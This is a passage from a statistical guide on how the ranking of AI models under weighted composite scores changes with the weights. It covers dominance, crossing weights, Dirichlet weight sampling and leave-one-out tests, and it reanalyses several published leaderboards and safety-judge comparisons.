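gap = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₖdₖ

Each d is the first model's mean rating on a dimension minus the second's. The first model dominates the second if it scores at least as well on every dimension and better on at least one. In that case, no term in the sum is negative and at least one is positive, so no set of positive weights can reverse the order.

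None of A, B and C dominates another. Model D, the weak model from the section on weights, scored 2.4 for correctness, 3.9 for safety and 2.6 for clarity. B beats it on all three dimensions. C also dominates D but ties with it on safety. The weights have to be positive because C and D would have equal composites if safety had all the weight.

A doesn't dominate D, because A's safety rating is 0.5 lower. But A loses to D only if safety has more than about three-quarters of the total weight. A lead can therefore be secure in practice even when one model doesn't dominate the other.

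Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, ranked four AI safety judges by a composite of three measures. GPT-5.4-mini came first under essentially all of 2,000 random weightings. Their results put it slightly behind the other judges on one measure (0.992 against 1.000), although they explain its lead by saying it was best on all three. By their figures, another judge would come first under between 1 and 2 per cent of random weightings.

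Dominance can settle many comparisons when dimensions tend to agree. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, applied it to 30,425 comparisons in which people had judged two models on four criteria and then picked an overall winner. Dominance decided 78.0 per cent of them. When dominance and the person's overall choice both gave a winner, the two differed only 0.9 per cent of the time.

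In these single comparisons, people could call a criterion a tie. Mean ratings seldom tie exactly, so a difference of 0.01 on one dimension can create or prevent dominance. The evaluator should check whether each difference exceeds its margin of error before calling a model dominant.

### Crossing weights

For pairs that dominance leaves open, the evaluator can calculate the crossing weight, at which the gap is zero. Suppose clarity keeps its weight of 0.2 and correctness has a weight of w, which leaves 0.8 − w for safety. A's lead over B is:

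0.6w − 1.0(0.8 − w) + 0.3 × 0.2 = 1.6w − 0.74

A leads only if w is greater than 0.74/1.6, or 0.4625. By the same calculation, A and C tie when w is about 0.36, and B and C tie when it is about 0.60, so there are four possible orders.

| Weight on correctness | Weight on safety | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.36 | Above 0.44 | B, C, A |
| 0.36 to 0.4625 | 0.3375 to 0.44 | B, A, C |
| 0.4625 to 0.60 | 0.20 to 0.3375 | A, B, C |
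| Above 0.60 | Below 0.20 | A, C, B |

Someone who can't say why correctness should have a weight of 0.50 and not 0.45 has no grounds for putting A first.

In this example, the result hardly depends on which dimension loses weight. Safety overtakes at about 0.34 if the weight comes from correctness, and at about 0.35 if it comes from clarity.

Each pair of models swaps places at most once along a line like this, so 15 models, which form 105 pairs, can appear in up to 106 different orders. Asudeh, Jagadish and colleagues (2018), in *On Obtaining Stable Rankings*, studied a ranking of computer science departments that combines two citation measures. Varying the one free weight from 0 to 1 produced 336 different orders of the top 100. With a weight of 0.3, Cornell came 11th, but that exact order of departments held for only 0.3 per cent of the possible weights. The order that held for the most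 weights, 2 per cent, put Cornell 10th.

### A model that can never come first

No model dominates C, but C cannot rank first under any weights. The average of A's and B's ratings is 4.1 for correctness, 3.9 for safety and 4.05 for clarity, while C has 4.0, 3.9 and 3.8. Because the average is at least as high as C's rating on every dimension, its composite is at least as high as C's under any weights, and the better of A and B scores at least as high as the average. C ties the average only if safety has all the weight, and B then ranks first with 4.4.

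A company that wants the top model under some weighted average can therefore drop C from the shortlist. This doesn't hold for other scoring rules. Under the minimum rule, C ties with B for first place.

*Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (2026) proposes reporting the set of models that no other model dominates, instead of a single ranking. That set would include C. Including it is appropriate if users may apply floors or minimum rules, but too generous if they will all use weighted averages.

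### Setting limits on the weights

Crossing weights are easy to interpret when only one weight shifts against another. If all the weights can vary, the evaluator can set limits for each and find the smallest and largest gap within those limits. Pan and colleagues accept an order only if the gap has the same sign throughout. The two extremes can be found by hand with three dimensions, but many dimensions require two linear programs, a standard type of optimization.

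Suppose the people who will use the models agree that each dimension deserves between 0.2 and 0.5 of the weight.

| Gap | Smallest | Largest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A − B | −0.29 | 0.19 | Undecided |
| A − C | −0.05 | 0.22 | Undecided |
| B − C | 0.03 | 0.24 | B above C |

The limits on the weights determine the order of B and C, which dominance did not determine. They exclude every extreme weighting but still leave the order of A and B undetermined.

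A related measure asks how much of the weight could be arbitrary before a lead disappears. Suppose a share ε of the weight goes wherever it hurts the leader most, while the rest follows the stated weights. The lead disappears when:

ε = lead / (lead + rival's largest advantage on any dimension)

For A's lead over B, this is 0.06/(0.06 + 1.0), or about 6 per cent. A leads C by 0.13, which would survive until 21 per cent of the weight was arbitrary. B leads C by only 0.07, but this would survive until 26 per cent, because C's largest advantage over B is 0.2. The size of a lead is therefore a poor guide to how well it survives other weights. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2009), in *Rank robustness of composite indices*, measured the robustness of individual comparisons in the Human Development Index and found that some held under any weights while others were quite fragile.

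Limits on the weights are additional value judgements, and they need evidence too. When Pan and colleagues required each of the four criteria to have between 0.20 and 0.40 of the weight, they could decide another 756 comparisons, or 2.5 per cent of the total. These decisions contradicted the person's choice 3.9 per cent of the time, about four times as often as dominance did. Another version allowed safety up to 0.55 of the weight, which left undecided all 238 comparisons in which safety alone favoured one model and the other three criteria favoured its rival.

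People who can't state limits on their weights may still be able to choose between examples. Pan and colleagues used up to four choices from each of 80 raters to narrow the possible weights, then predicted the same raters' later choices. Narrowing the weights allowed 106 extra predictions, of which 16 were wrong. Apparently, either four choices are too few to establish a person's weights reliably, or some people don't choose by a weighted sum.

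### Sampling the weights

Limits on the weights show whether a reversal is possible, but not what share of the acceptable weightings cause it. The evaluator can estimate that share by drawing thousands of sets of weights at random within the limits and ranking the models under each.

The usual source of random weights is the Dirichlet distribution, which produces positive numbers that add up to 1. It has one parameter, αᵢ, for each dimension, and its density is proportional to:

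w₁^(α₁−1) × w₂^(α₂−1) × … × wₖ^(αₖ−1)

If every α is 1, the exponents are zero, so all sets of weights are equally likely. Values below 1 favour sets that put nearly all the weight on one dimension, while equal values above 1 favour sets close to equal weights.

With three dimensions, the possible weights form a triangle with one dimension at each corner. A and B tie along a straight line that meets the side between safety and correctness where correctness has 0.625 of the weight, and the side between safety and clarity where clarity has 0.769. B wins between this line and the safety corner, an area that covers 0.625 × 0.769, or 48 per cent, of the triangle. A wins in the other 52 per cent. The table gives the results for all three models when every weighting is equally likely.

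| Model | First | Second | Third | Average weights that put it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52% | 17% | 31% | 0.45/0.15/0.40 |
| B | 48% | 33% | 19% | 0.21/0.54/0.26 |
| C | 0% | 50% | 50% | None |

Researchers in decision analysis call this method stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis. As *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026) explains, the last column shows which weights would justify putting a model first, rather than which model comes first under given weights. A reader who would give safety 0.15 of the weight can see that A is the natural choice, and one who would give it half can see the case for B.

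Ranking the models by these percentages still depends on a choice of weights, because treating all weightings as equally likely is an assumption about what users value. The order also depends on the measure used, since A comes first slightly more often than B, but B has the better average rank, 1.71 against 1.79.

An evaluator who has stated weights can centre the distribution on them. If each α is the stated weight mᵢ multiplied by a number κ, called the concentration, the average weights equal the stated ones and their standard deviations are:

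standard deviation of wᵢ = √(mᵢ(1 − mᵢ) / (κ + 1))

Suppose the experts who chose a weight of 0.5 for correctness would accept anything from roughly 0.4 to 0.6. If that range covers two standard deviations on each side of 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.05 and κ is 0.25/0.0025 − 1, or 99. The table shows how A's chances depend on κ, with weights centred on 0.5/0.3/0.2.

| Concentration κ | Standard deviation of correctness's weight | A comes first |
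|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.15 | 63% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | Over 99% |

A publisher could therefore make almost any lead look secure by choosing a high enough concentration. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, tried several concentrations on a leaderboard that combines six benchmarks. The leader changed in 63 per cent of draws when every α was 0.1, but in only 12 per cent when every α was 10. A claim that a ranking survives random weights means little unless the publisher also reports the distribution the weights were drawn from.

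Seth and McGillivray (2018), in *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness*, criticize earlier studies for giving too little guidance on which alternative weights to test. For an AI evaluation, a reasonable starting point is the range of weights that the experts each chose. If their weights for safety ran from 0.2 to 0.5, the test should cover at least that range.

### Dropping one dimension at a time

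A leave-one-out test removes each dimension in turn and rescales the other weights to add up to 1. It shows which dimensions a ranking depends on.

| Dimension dropped | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.06 | 4.00 | 3.93 | A, B, C |
| Correctness | 3.72 | 4.20 | 3.86 | B, C, A |
| Safety | 4.34 | 3.83 | 3.94 | A, C, B |
| Clarity | 4.025 | 4.025 | 3.96 | A and B tie, then C |

Dropping clarity from the composite leaves A and B tied, because A's advantage on correctness and B's on safety cancel out under the stated weights. A leads only because its prose is slightly clearer, and clarity is the dimension with the least weight. A health service would want to know this before choosing A.

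Safety is included in the composite to affect the result, so it isn't a flaw if the ranking changes when safety is dropped. A dimension may still be needed even if dropping it leaves the ranking unchanged. For example, current models might all be equally safe, but the next one might not be.

Dropping one dimension is also a less demanding test when there are more dimensions. *FinTrace* (2026), which ranks 13 models on financial tasks, averages nine metrics equally. Dropping one raises the weight of each of the others only from 11.1 to 12.5 per cent, and five of the nine drops left the ranking unchanged. Better evidence of stability comes from a larger change, which gave the three metrics calculated by an algorithm the same total weight as the six rated by an AI judge. Agreement with the published ranking was still 0.974, the value of Kendall's tau when one of the 78 pairs of models swaps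 order.

If two dimensions measure nearly the same thing, dropping either one has little effect because the other remains, so the evaluator should drop both together.

### Why correlated dimensions do not guarantee a stable order

The section on weights gave the correlation between two composites for standardized dimensions that all correlate equally. For any dimensions and any two sets of weights, u and w, it is:

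correlation = ΣᵢΣⱼ uᵢwⱼcᵢⱼ / √(ΣᵢΣⱼ uᵢuⱼcᵢⱼ × ΣᵢΣⱼ wᵢwⱼcᵢⱼ)

Here cᵢⱼ is the covariance of dimensions i and j, or the variance of dimension i when i = j. With the standard deviations and correlations from that section's example, the numerator is 0.354 for weights of 0.5/0.3/0.2 and 0.3/0.5/0.2. The two composites have variances of 0.449 and 0.297, so their correlation is 0.354/√(0.449 × 0.297), or 0.97.

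Yet the same change of weights moves A from first place to last. This can occur despite the 0.97 because that figure covers only responses from one model. A's good responses may be both more correct and safer than its bad ones, even though A is on average more correct and less safe than B.

A high correlation between the models' own composites leaves room for reversals too. If the two composites follow a bivariate normal distribution, the share of pairs that they put in opposite orders is:

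share of pairs reversed = arccos(correlation) / π

The angle is in radians. A correlation of 0.97 gives 7.8 per cent reversed pairs, or about 8 of the 105 pairs among 15 models. At 0.99 the share is still 4.5 per cent. The reversed pairs are mostly models with similar scores, and the leading models on a benchmark often have close scores.

Positive correlation between the components helps the leaderboard as a whole survive other weights. In *Composite Indices*, Foster, McGillivray and Seth connect the share of comparisons that hold under other weights to how strongly the components are associated. But a strong association doesn't guarantee that any particular comparison will hold.

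### How well one score can follow two dimensions

Correlation also limits what any composite can tell a reader about its parts. Let x₁ and x₂ be the models' scores on two dimensions that correlate at r, and let c be their composite score, with each of the three rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. Covariances between them are then correlations, so:

correlation of c with x₁ + correlation of c with x₂ = covariance of c with (x₁ + x₂)

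A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of c is 1, and the variance of x₁ + x₂ is 1 + 1 + 2r, so the two correlations add up to at most √(2 + 2r). The lower of them can't be more than half of that:

ceiling = ½√(2 + 2r) = √((1 + r)/2)

Weighting the two rescaled dimensions equally reaches the ceiling.

| Correlation between the dimensions | Ceiling |
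|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.97 |
| 0.6 | 0.89 |
| 0.3 | 0.81 |
| 0 | 0.71 |
| −0.64 | 0.42 |
| −0.98 | 0.10 |

Sha and Zhao prove this result for weighted sums of two benchmarks. The argument above doesn't depend on how c was calculated, so it also covers a judge's overall verdicts and composites with more dimensions.

Correctness and safety correlate at −0.98 across models A, B and C, so no single score can correlate above 0.10 with both. The composite with weights of 0.5/0.3/0.2 correlates at 0.62 with correctness and −0.46 with safety, so ranking models by it would tend to place less safe ones higher.

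The ceiling depends on which models are compared. Sha and Zhao found a correlation of −0.64 between a mathematics benchmark and a reasoning benchmark among 188 well-known models, which gives a ceiling of 0.42. Across all 4,576 models on the leaderboard, the correlation was about 0.5, and the ceiling would be 0.87. A buyer choosing between a few similar models needs to know the correlation among those models.

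### Varying weights and prompts together

The tests so far treat the mean ratings as exact. To include sampling error, the evaluator can draw as many prompts as the test contains, at random and with replacement, using the same draw for every model. The evaluator then recalculates each model's mean ratings, draws a set of weights, and ranks the models. When the whole procedure is repeated several thousand times, the share of repetitions in which A beats B reflects both sampling error and uncertainty about the weights. *Stochastic Multiobjective Acceptability Analysis for the Choquet integral preference model* (2013) sets out the same idea formally, with one probability distribution for the scores and another for the weights.

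With 200 prompts and the stated weights, the standard error of A's lead was 0.047. Resampling only the prompts would put A ahead of B in about 90 per cent of repetitions. Varying only the weights, with a concentration of 100, puts A ahead in 80 per cent, and varying both puts A ahead in about 76 per cent.

All three figures are worth reporting because the remedies differ. With 2,000 prompts, the combined figure would rise only to about 80 per cent. The remaining uncertainty comes from disagreement about how much each criterion matters, which more testing can't resolve.

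If prompts come in groups, such as ten questions about each drug, the evaluator should resample whole groups. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) compared ways of resampling SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks from multiple code repositories. Its adjustment to the top score was 1.12 percentage points when it resampled individual tasks and 1.16 when it resampled whole repositories. Grouping made little difference there, but it may matter more on other benchmarks.

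An evaluator with several judges can draw judges at random too, because resampling prompts doesn't reveal a judge's bias.

### Do extreme weights make every ranking look fragile?

A publisher could fairly object that the uniform distribution includes many weights nobody would use. With three dimensions, 28 per cent of its draws give at least one dimension less than 5 per cent of the weight. If a ranking changes only when safety has almost no weight, that sensitivity doesn't matter to a health service.

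Chen and Jagadish (2026), in *The General Stability of Ranking*, add that the usual measure of stability is too strict. It is the share of acceptable weights that reproduce the entire ranking, so a swap between the last two items counts as much as a new leader. They ranked 30 universities on eight attributes and drew two million sets of weights, of which only ten reproduced the full order. But on average 93 per cent of the original top five stayed there, and all five did in 69 per cent of draws.

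Their alternative gives each draw a credit between 0 and 1, depending on how much of the ranking survives, and averages the credits. The user decides which changes matter. Someone choosing one model could give a draw full credit if the leader stays the same and none otherwise. With all weights equally likely, the average credit is 52 per cent because A leads in that share of draws. The full order A, B, C recurs in only 33 per cent.

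A's lead over B is fragile even if the objection is right. It disappears after a shift of less than 0.04 in the weights, and the order of A and B remains undecided when every dimension must have a weight between 0.2 and 0.5. The objection does matter for A's lead over D, which disappears only when safety has more than three-quarters of the weight. The remedy is to test only weights that somebody would defend, and to choose that range before seeing the scores.

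Asudeh and colleagues go further and suggest that publishers look for the most stable ranking within an acceptable range of weights. This is risky for a composite that expresses values, because the weights that give the most stable ranking may not be the ones users want. The same was true of the weights that maximize reliability. Chen and Jagadish use stability only to check a ranking, not to choose one.

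### What to publish

The most useful thing to publish is each model's mean rating on every dimension, because readers can then apply their own weights. Weng and colleagues do this for their judges, and describe the weights in the composite as their own prior. Publishing the ratings for each prompt also lets readers resample the prompts.

The evaluator should also give the reasons for the weights and the range of alternatives tested. A reader can dispute a reason such as "Safety has a weight of 0.3 because two pharmacists judged a missing warning to be about 60 per cent as serious as a factual error". The crossing weights for the leading models show how much such a dispute would matter.

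A model's rank range is the best and worst rank it gets under the tested weights. The running example would look like this with each weight between 0.2 and 0.5.

| Model | Correctness | Safety | Clarity | Composite, weights 0.5/0.3/0.2 | Rank range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.4 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 4.06 | 1–3 |
| B | 3.8 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 4.00 | 1–2 |
| C | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.93 | 2–3 |

The ranges don't show that B beats C under all of these weights, so the evaluator should separately list the pairs whose order never changes. The ranges also leave out sampling error. B's lead over C can be as small as 0.03, and confirming a lead that small would take roughly 2,000 prompts. With 200 prompts, the evaluator should leave all three pairs unordered.

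Ranges that include sampling error depend on the chosen confidence level, so a report should state that level alongside them. In *SOTA or Luck?*, the leading group on SWE-bench Verified contains 13 models at 80 per cent, 24 at 95 per cent and 29 at 99 per cent.

A paper can also state in a few sentences how much of the ranking survives other weights, for readers who won't study a table. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), a benchmark of how models change register in response to prompts, reports that the same four models took the top places under every composite rule it tried. It also states that the order within the top three depends on the weights.

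Evaluators can ask an AI judge for an overall verdict on the unordered pairs, but when the judge doesn't state its trade-off, readers can't see the weights behind the verdict or test any others. Pan and colleagues showed GPT-6.1 Sol 200 pairs of responses in which each response was better on at least one criterion. The judge saw each pair in both orders and wasn't told how to trade the criteria off. It named a winner in 176 of the 400 cases, and in 119 of those it didn't state what trade-off it had made.

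## What happened when published leaderboards were reweighted

Several teams have reweighted published leaderboards to see how the rankings changed. The results range from a single swap in the middle of the table to a new leader in more than a third of trials. Most teams published their component scores, so a reader can calculate the weights at which two models swap places and try others that the teams did not test.

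### Rankings that hardly moved

In *FinTrace*, 13 models answer 800 financial questions by calling data tools. An algorithm calculates three of the nine metrics: whether the model picked the right tools, how few steps it needed and how rarely it repeated a call. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rates the other six, including the logic of the steps and the correctness of the final answer, from 1 to 5. The team divides these ratings by 5 and averages all nine metrics, so the algorithmic metrics have a third of the weight. The team also tried giving them half the weight. The table shows the leader and the closest contests.

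| Model | Algorithmic metrics | Judged metrics | Published score | Score with half the weight on each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.940 | 0.712 | 0.788 (1st) | 0.826 (1st) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.891 | 0.680 | 0.750 (2nd) | 0.786 (2nd) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.921 | 0.646 | 0.737 (3rd) | 0.784 (3rd) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.745 | 0.512 | 0.589 (8th) | 0.628 (9th) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.777 | 0.490 | 0.585 (9th) | 0.633 (8th) |

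Only the last two models change places, which accounts for the tau of 0.974 in the previous section. Two other rules produced the same single swap. One split the judged metrics into process and outcome and gave each of the three groups a third of the weight. The other took the median of the nine metrics instead of the average.

Second place is less secure than that tau suggests. Claude Sonnet 4.6's lead over GPT-5.4 shrinks from 0.013 to 0.002, and GPT-5.4 would overtake it if the algorithmic metrics had more than 54 per cent of the weight.

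First place is less sensitive to the choice of weights. Claude Opus 4.6 scores at least as well as eight of its 12 rivals on every metric, so reweighting cannot put any of those eight ahead of it. GPT-5.4, the strongest of the other four, beats it only on number of steps and final-answer correctness. To put GPT-5.4 first, an evaluator would have to move at least 0.26 of the weight from other metrics to final-answer correctness.

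Some weightings are not worth testing because nobody would use them to choose a financial assistant. For example, Qwen 3.5 9B comes last overall but has perfect scores for steps and repetition because it makes very few tool calls. It would come first if those two metrics together had more than about 95.5 per cent of the weight.

Changing the judge altered the order more than changing the weights did. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, two pairs of adjacent models swapped places, including those ranked second and third, and tau fell to 0.949.

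*StoreBench* uses software, not a judge, to score how well an AI agent runs a simulated clothing shop. The business score is the growth in the shop's net assets, measured against simple scripted strategies. Reliability combines on-time shipping with the handling of returns, and continuity is the share of working periods the agent attended. The table lists the weights in that order.

| Model | Business | Reliability | Published weights, 0.7/0.2/0.1 | Weights 0.5/0.4/0.1 | Business only |
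|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.614 | 0.852 | 0.700 | 0.748 | 0.614 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.573 | 0.834 | 0.668 | 0.720 | 0.573 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.520 | 0.822 | 0.629 | 0.689 | 0.520 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.465 | 0.805 | 0.587 | 0.655 | 0.465 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.440 | 0.719 | 0.552 | 0.608 | 0.440 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.398 | 0.799 | 0.538 | 0.619 | 0.398 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 0.226 | 0.644 | 0.387 | 0.471 | 0.226 |

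Moving 0.2 of the weight from business to reliability puts GPT-5.6 Sol ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash, and no other pair changes places.

The component scores determine the order of 20 of the 21 pairs of models under any positive weights, which is a stronger result than testing three sets of weights could give. Every model scores 1.000 on continuity, so that component can't affect the order. On the other two components, each of the top four models dominates every model below it, and Gemini and GPT both dominate Muse Spark. The remaining pair, Gemini and GPT, ties when business has a weight of about 0.59 and continuity's weight stays at 0.1. These two models also change places if they are ranked by pass rate instead of average score, because GPT passes 19 per cent of its trials and Gemini 15 per cent.

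The comparison with people is less stable. Human experts who ran the same shop averaged 0.599 for business and 0.944 for reliability, and their composite was 0.708, against DeepSeek's 0.700. DeepSeek would score higher than the experts if the weight on business rose from 0.70 to more than 0.77 and the weight on reliability fell by the same amount. Which human attempts are counted matters more than the weights. In three of the 33 human results, a later attempt replaced an earlier one. If the earliest completed attempts had counted instead, the human average would have been 0.656, below both DeepSeek and Claude Opus 4.8.

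The top of the ranking also depends on weighting the tasks equally. DeepSeek and Claude Opus 4.8 each have the best model score on four of the 11 tasks. Opus leads on the four that involve a supplier failure, a sudden fall in demand, a trade war and a combination of shocks, where it averages 0.69 to DeepSeek's 0.63. Those four tasks have 36 per cent of the weight, and Opus would rank above DeepSeek overall if they had more than 58 per cent. A shop owner who worries mainly about crises might reasonably prefer Opus.

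A separate task covers a full simulated year and uses different agent software. On that task, five of the 21 model pairs changed order, and Qwen3.8-Max rose from fourth to second. The cause is unclear because the software also differed, but the change is much larger than the single swap from reweighting.

### A stable winner until the policy changed

The judges that Weng and colleagues compared read a record of an AI agent's actions and a written safety policy, then decide whether the agent behaved safely. A good judge should give the same verdict when the policy is reworded without a change in meaning, and a more lenient one when the policy is relaxed. The composite subtracts points for three kinds of failure, weighted 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3:

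- verdicts that change after a rewording, beyond those that change when the judge simply runs again
- changes in the wrong direction after the policy is relaxed, as a share of all changes in that test
- changes on clear-cut cases after a rewording, as a share of all the changes observed in the rewording tests

| Judge | Rewording | Wrong direction | Clear-cut cases | Composite | Composite with a second policy |
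|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.1% | 0.8% | 18% | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 0% | 31% | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.5% | 0% | 43% | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.6–26.6% | 0% | 29% | 0.03–0.41 | 0.45–0.65 |

The table shows why GPT-5.4-mini came first under nearly all of the 2,000 random weightings. It leads by up to 25 percentage points on clear-cut cases and is worse only on wrong-direction changes, where the judges differ by less than one point.

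Which model comes last depends on how the evaluator treats malformed answers. Gemini 3 Flash often returned them, which explains its ranges. Gemini usually comes last if each one counts as a changed verdict. If the evaluator leaves them out, DeepSeek comes last under most weights.

The winner had looked secure under any reasonable weights, but the weighting test also held the safety policy fixed. When Weng and colleagues repeated the study with a policy organized around different risk categories, DeepSeek rose from 0.28 to 0.66 and took first place. By their rounded figures, if Gemini's malformed answers count as changes, DeepSeek would lead under about 39 per cent of random weightings, GPT-5.4-mini under 36 per cent and Claude Haiku under 26 per cent.

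Which judge ranks first also depends on which judges are compared. The authors also tested a larger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol. It had no excess changes after rewording and no changes in the wrong direction, but 31 per cent of its changes were on clear-cut cases. Its composite score is 0.54. If added to the original comparison, it would rank first in about 13 per cent of random weightings.

### Rankings whose leader changed

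Sha and Zhao reweighted Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which averages six tests: IFEval (following instructions), BBH and MuSR (reasoning), MATH, GPQA (science) and MMLU-Pro (knowledge). The arithmetic of weighting is the same as for a rubric, but the components are test scores rather than a judge's ratings of one response on several dimensions, so a halo effect can't explain why they correlate.

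They drew 10,000 sets of weights from Dirichlet distributions centred on equal weights. The table shows how often the leader under equal weights lost first place. The middle column gives the typical distance of each weight from 1/6, calculated from the formula in the previous section.

| Dirichlet parameter | Standard deviation of each weight | Leader changes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 12% |
| 5 | 0.07 | 19% |
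| 1 (all weightings equally likely) | 0.14 | 38% |
| 0.1 | 0.29 | 63% |

When all weightings were equally likely, 23 different models ranked first at least once. The model that leads under equal weights ranks 441st of 4,576 on MATH, so a buyer who mainly needs mathematics would do better to look at that test alone.

Dropping MMLU-Pro moved the leader to fourth place, even though MMLU-Pro correlates at 0.96 with BBH. Sha and Zhao call the two benchmarks nearly interchangeable, but that correlation is across thousands of models. The best models can still score slightly differently on the two, and those small differences decide which model comes first.

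The ranking as a whole barely changed. Kendall's tau between the rankings with and without MMLU-Pro is 0.946, so only about 2.7 per cent of pairs reversed, and nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten. In StoreBench, the swap between Gemini and GPT gives a lower tau, 0.905, because there are only 21 pairs, but the top four positions did not change. A high tau is therefore weak evidence that first place is secure, especially on a long leaderboard.

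Removing more tests changed the ranking more. With only IFEval, MATH and MuSR, which Sha and Zhao chose because they overlap little, tau fell to 0.837 and five of the original top ten models stayed in the top ten. Among subsets of four tests, tau with the full ranking ranged from 0.764 to 0.943. Sha and Zhao conclude that the choice of tests affects the ranking more than the choice of weights. But dropping a test is an extreme form of reweighting, since it sets that test's weight to zero.

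*Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* tests only eight models. It measures how much a model's answers change when it is asked for its own view instead of expert opinion. The composite score gives a weight of 0.2 to the increase in first-person wording such as "I think", 0.5 to the increase in sentences that take a position, and 0.3 to the change in the answer's meaning, then adds a bonus of up to 25 per cent for taking consistent positions. A higher score means a larger shift, which isn't always desirable. The top three models had close scores.

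| Model | First-person wording | Sentences taking a position | Change in meaning | Consistency | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.975 | 0.523 | 1.000 | 0.257 | 0.805 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.982 | 0.539 | 0.855 | 0.329 | 0.782 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.000 | 0.552 | 0.855 | 0.266 | 0.781 |

The paper does not name a winner in this group because the order depends on the weights. Removing the consistency bonus alone puts Gemma ahead of Claude. The 95 per cent intervals also overlap heavily, for example 0.784 to 0.849 for DeepSeek and 0.749 to 0.820 for Gemma.

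DeepSeek kept first place under all four alternative sets of weights in the paper because each gave the change in meaning at least 0.2 of the weight. DeepSeek is behind both rivals on everything else. In the paper, Gemma overtook it only when first-person wording or position-taking sentences were the sole component of the score. Gemma would also take the lead if at least 0.13 of the weight moved from the change in meaning to position-taking sentences, leaving the change in meaning with 0.17 or less.

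DeepSeek's advantage on that component comes partly from scaling. The raw measure, a distance between numerical representations of two answers, ranged only from 0.158 to 0.210 across the eight models. The team divided it by 0.199 and capped the result at 1, which makes each difference about five times as large. With the raw distances and the same weights, Gemma would come first and DeepSeek third. The data don't determine how much a unit of distance should count relative to a unit of position-taking, so neither version is the correct one.

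The component has another weakness, which the paper lists among its design flaws. It compares answers to a neutral question with answers about expert opinion, while the other two shifts compare expert opinion with the model's own view. DeepSeek's first place therefore depends on the one component that makes a different comparison. Correcting the component would be better than reweighting it.

### Safety penalties and overall verdicts

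Some published adjustments do not change weights at all. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, analysed 26,804 comparisons in which clinicians chose between two AI answers to a medical question. The clinicians also rated the answers from −2 to +2 on harmlessness, accuracy and other criteria, with negative ratings for clinically meaningful failures. The study converts the choices into a preference score for each model with the Bradley-Terry model:

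probability that A is preferred to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(A's score − B's score))

The most preferred model was not the safest. The table covers the seven models that clinicians did not test on medical images.

| Model | Preference score | Mean harmlessness | Harmlessness failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.82 | 0.82 | 18.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 0.92 | 7.2% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.41 | 1.16 | 5.0% |
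| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 14.5% |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.01 | 1.05 | 9.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Meditron | −0.25 | 0.93 | 14.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 1.19 | 6.8% |

Kendall's tau between the models' rankings by preference score and by mean harmlessness is −0.52. The model with the highest preference score is rated least harmless, and the one with the lowest is rated most harmless.

To include safety in the ranking, Elhassan and colleagues reversed a clinician's choice whenever the rejected answer was rated higher for harmlessness or accuracy. Recalculating the preference scores after these reversals changed the order of the models. The rule is close to a veto, because a one-point advantage in safety overrides any advantage in clarity or completeness.

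The rule also behaves oddly when the two safety criteria disagree. If one answer is more harmless and the other more accurate, the rejected answer is always better on one criterion, so the rule reverses whichever choice the clinician makes. A clinician who weighed both criteria and picked the more harmless answer would be counted as voting for the more harmful one. A rule that reversed a choice only when the rejected answer was at least as good on both criteria and better on one would avoid this.

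This kind of adjustment cannot correct for differences in the tasks. Clinicians tested five other models on images of heart traces, a category in which 89.9 per cent of answers were inaccurate or harmful. Those five models failed on accuracy 26 to 42 per cent of the time, compared with 0 to 18 per cent for the seven in the table. Giving accuracy more weight would therefore penalize models for having faced harder questions. Elhassan and colleagues warn against reading their results as a direct comparison of models, and even the seven in the table may have answered different mixes of questions.

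Reweighting also has limits when a leaderboard ranks models by an overall verdict. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for auditing the behaviour of AI models, with a ranking by overall "misaligned behavior" score. The leading models' scores were close. If a judge assigns such a score directly, there are no weights to vary, and a reader would have to build a composite from the separate dimension scores to see whether the same model leads. Scores from two versions of an auditing tool are comparable only if both versions use the same judge, test scenarios and scoring instructions.

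### Why some leaders kept first place

The studies tried different ranges of weights, so their figures are hard to compare. The next table makes the leaderboards comparable by treating every set of positive weights as equally likely. The figure for the Open LLM Leaderboard comes from Sha and Zhao's simulation, and the others are calculated from the component scores.

| Leaderboard | Models | Weighted components | Weightings that change the leader |
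|---|---|---|---|
| *StoreBench* | 7 | 3 | 0% |
| *FinTrace* | 13 | 9 | 1% |
| Weng and colleagues, first policy | 4 | 3 | 1–2% |
| *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* | 8 | 3 | 31% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard, from Sha and Zhao | 4,576 | 6 | 38% |
| Running example | 3 | 3 | 48% |
| Weng and colleagues, second policy | 4 | 3 | 61% |

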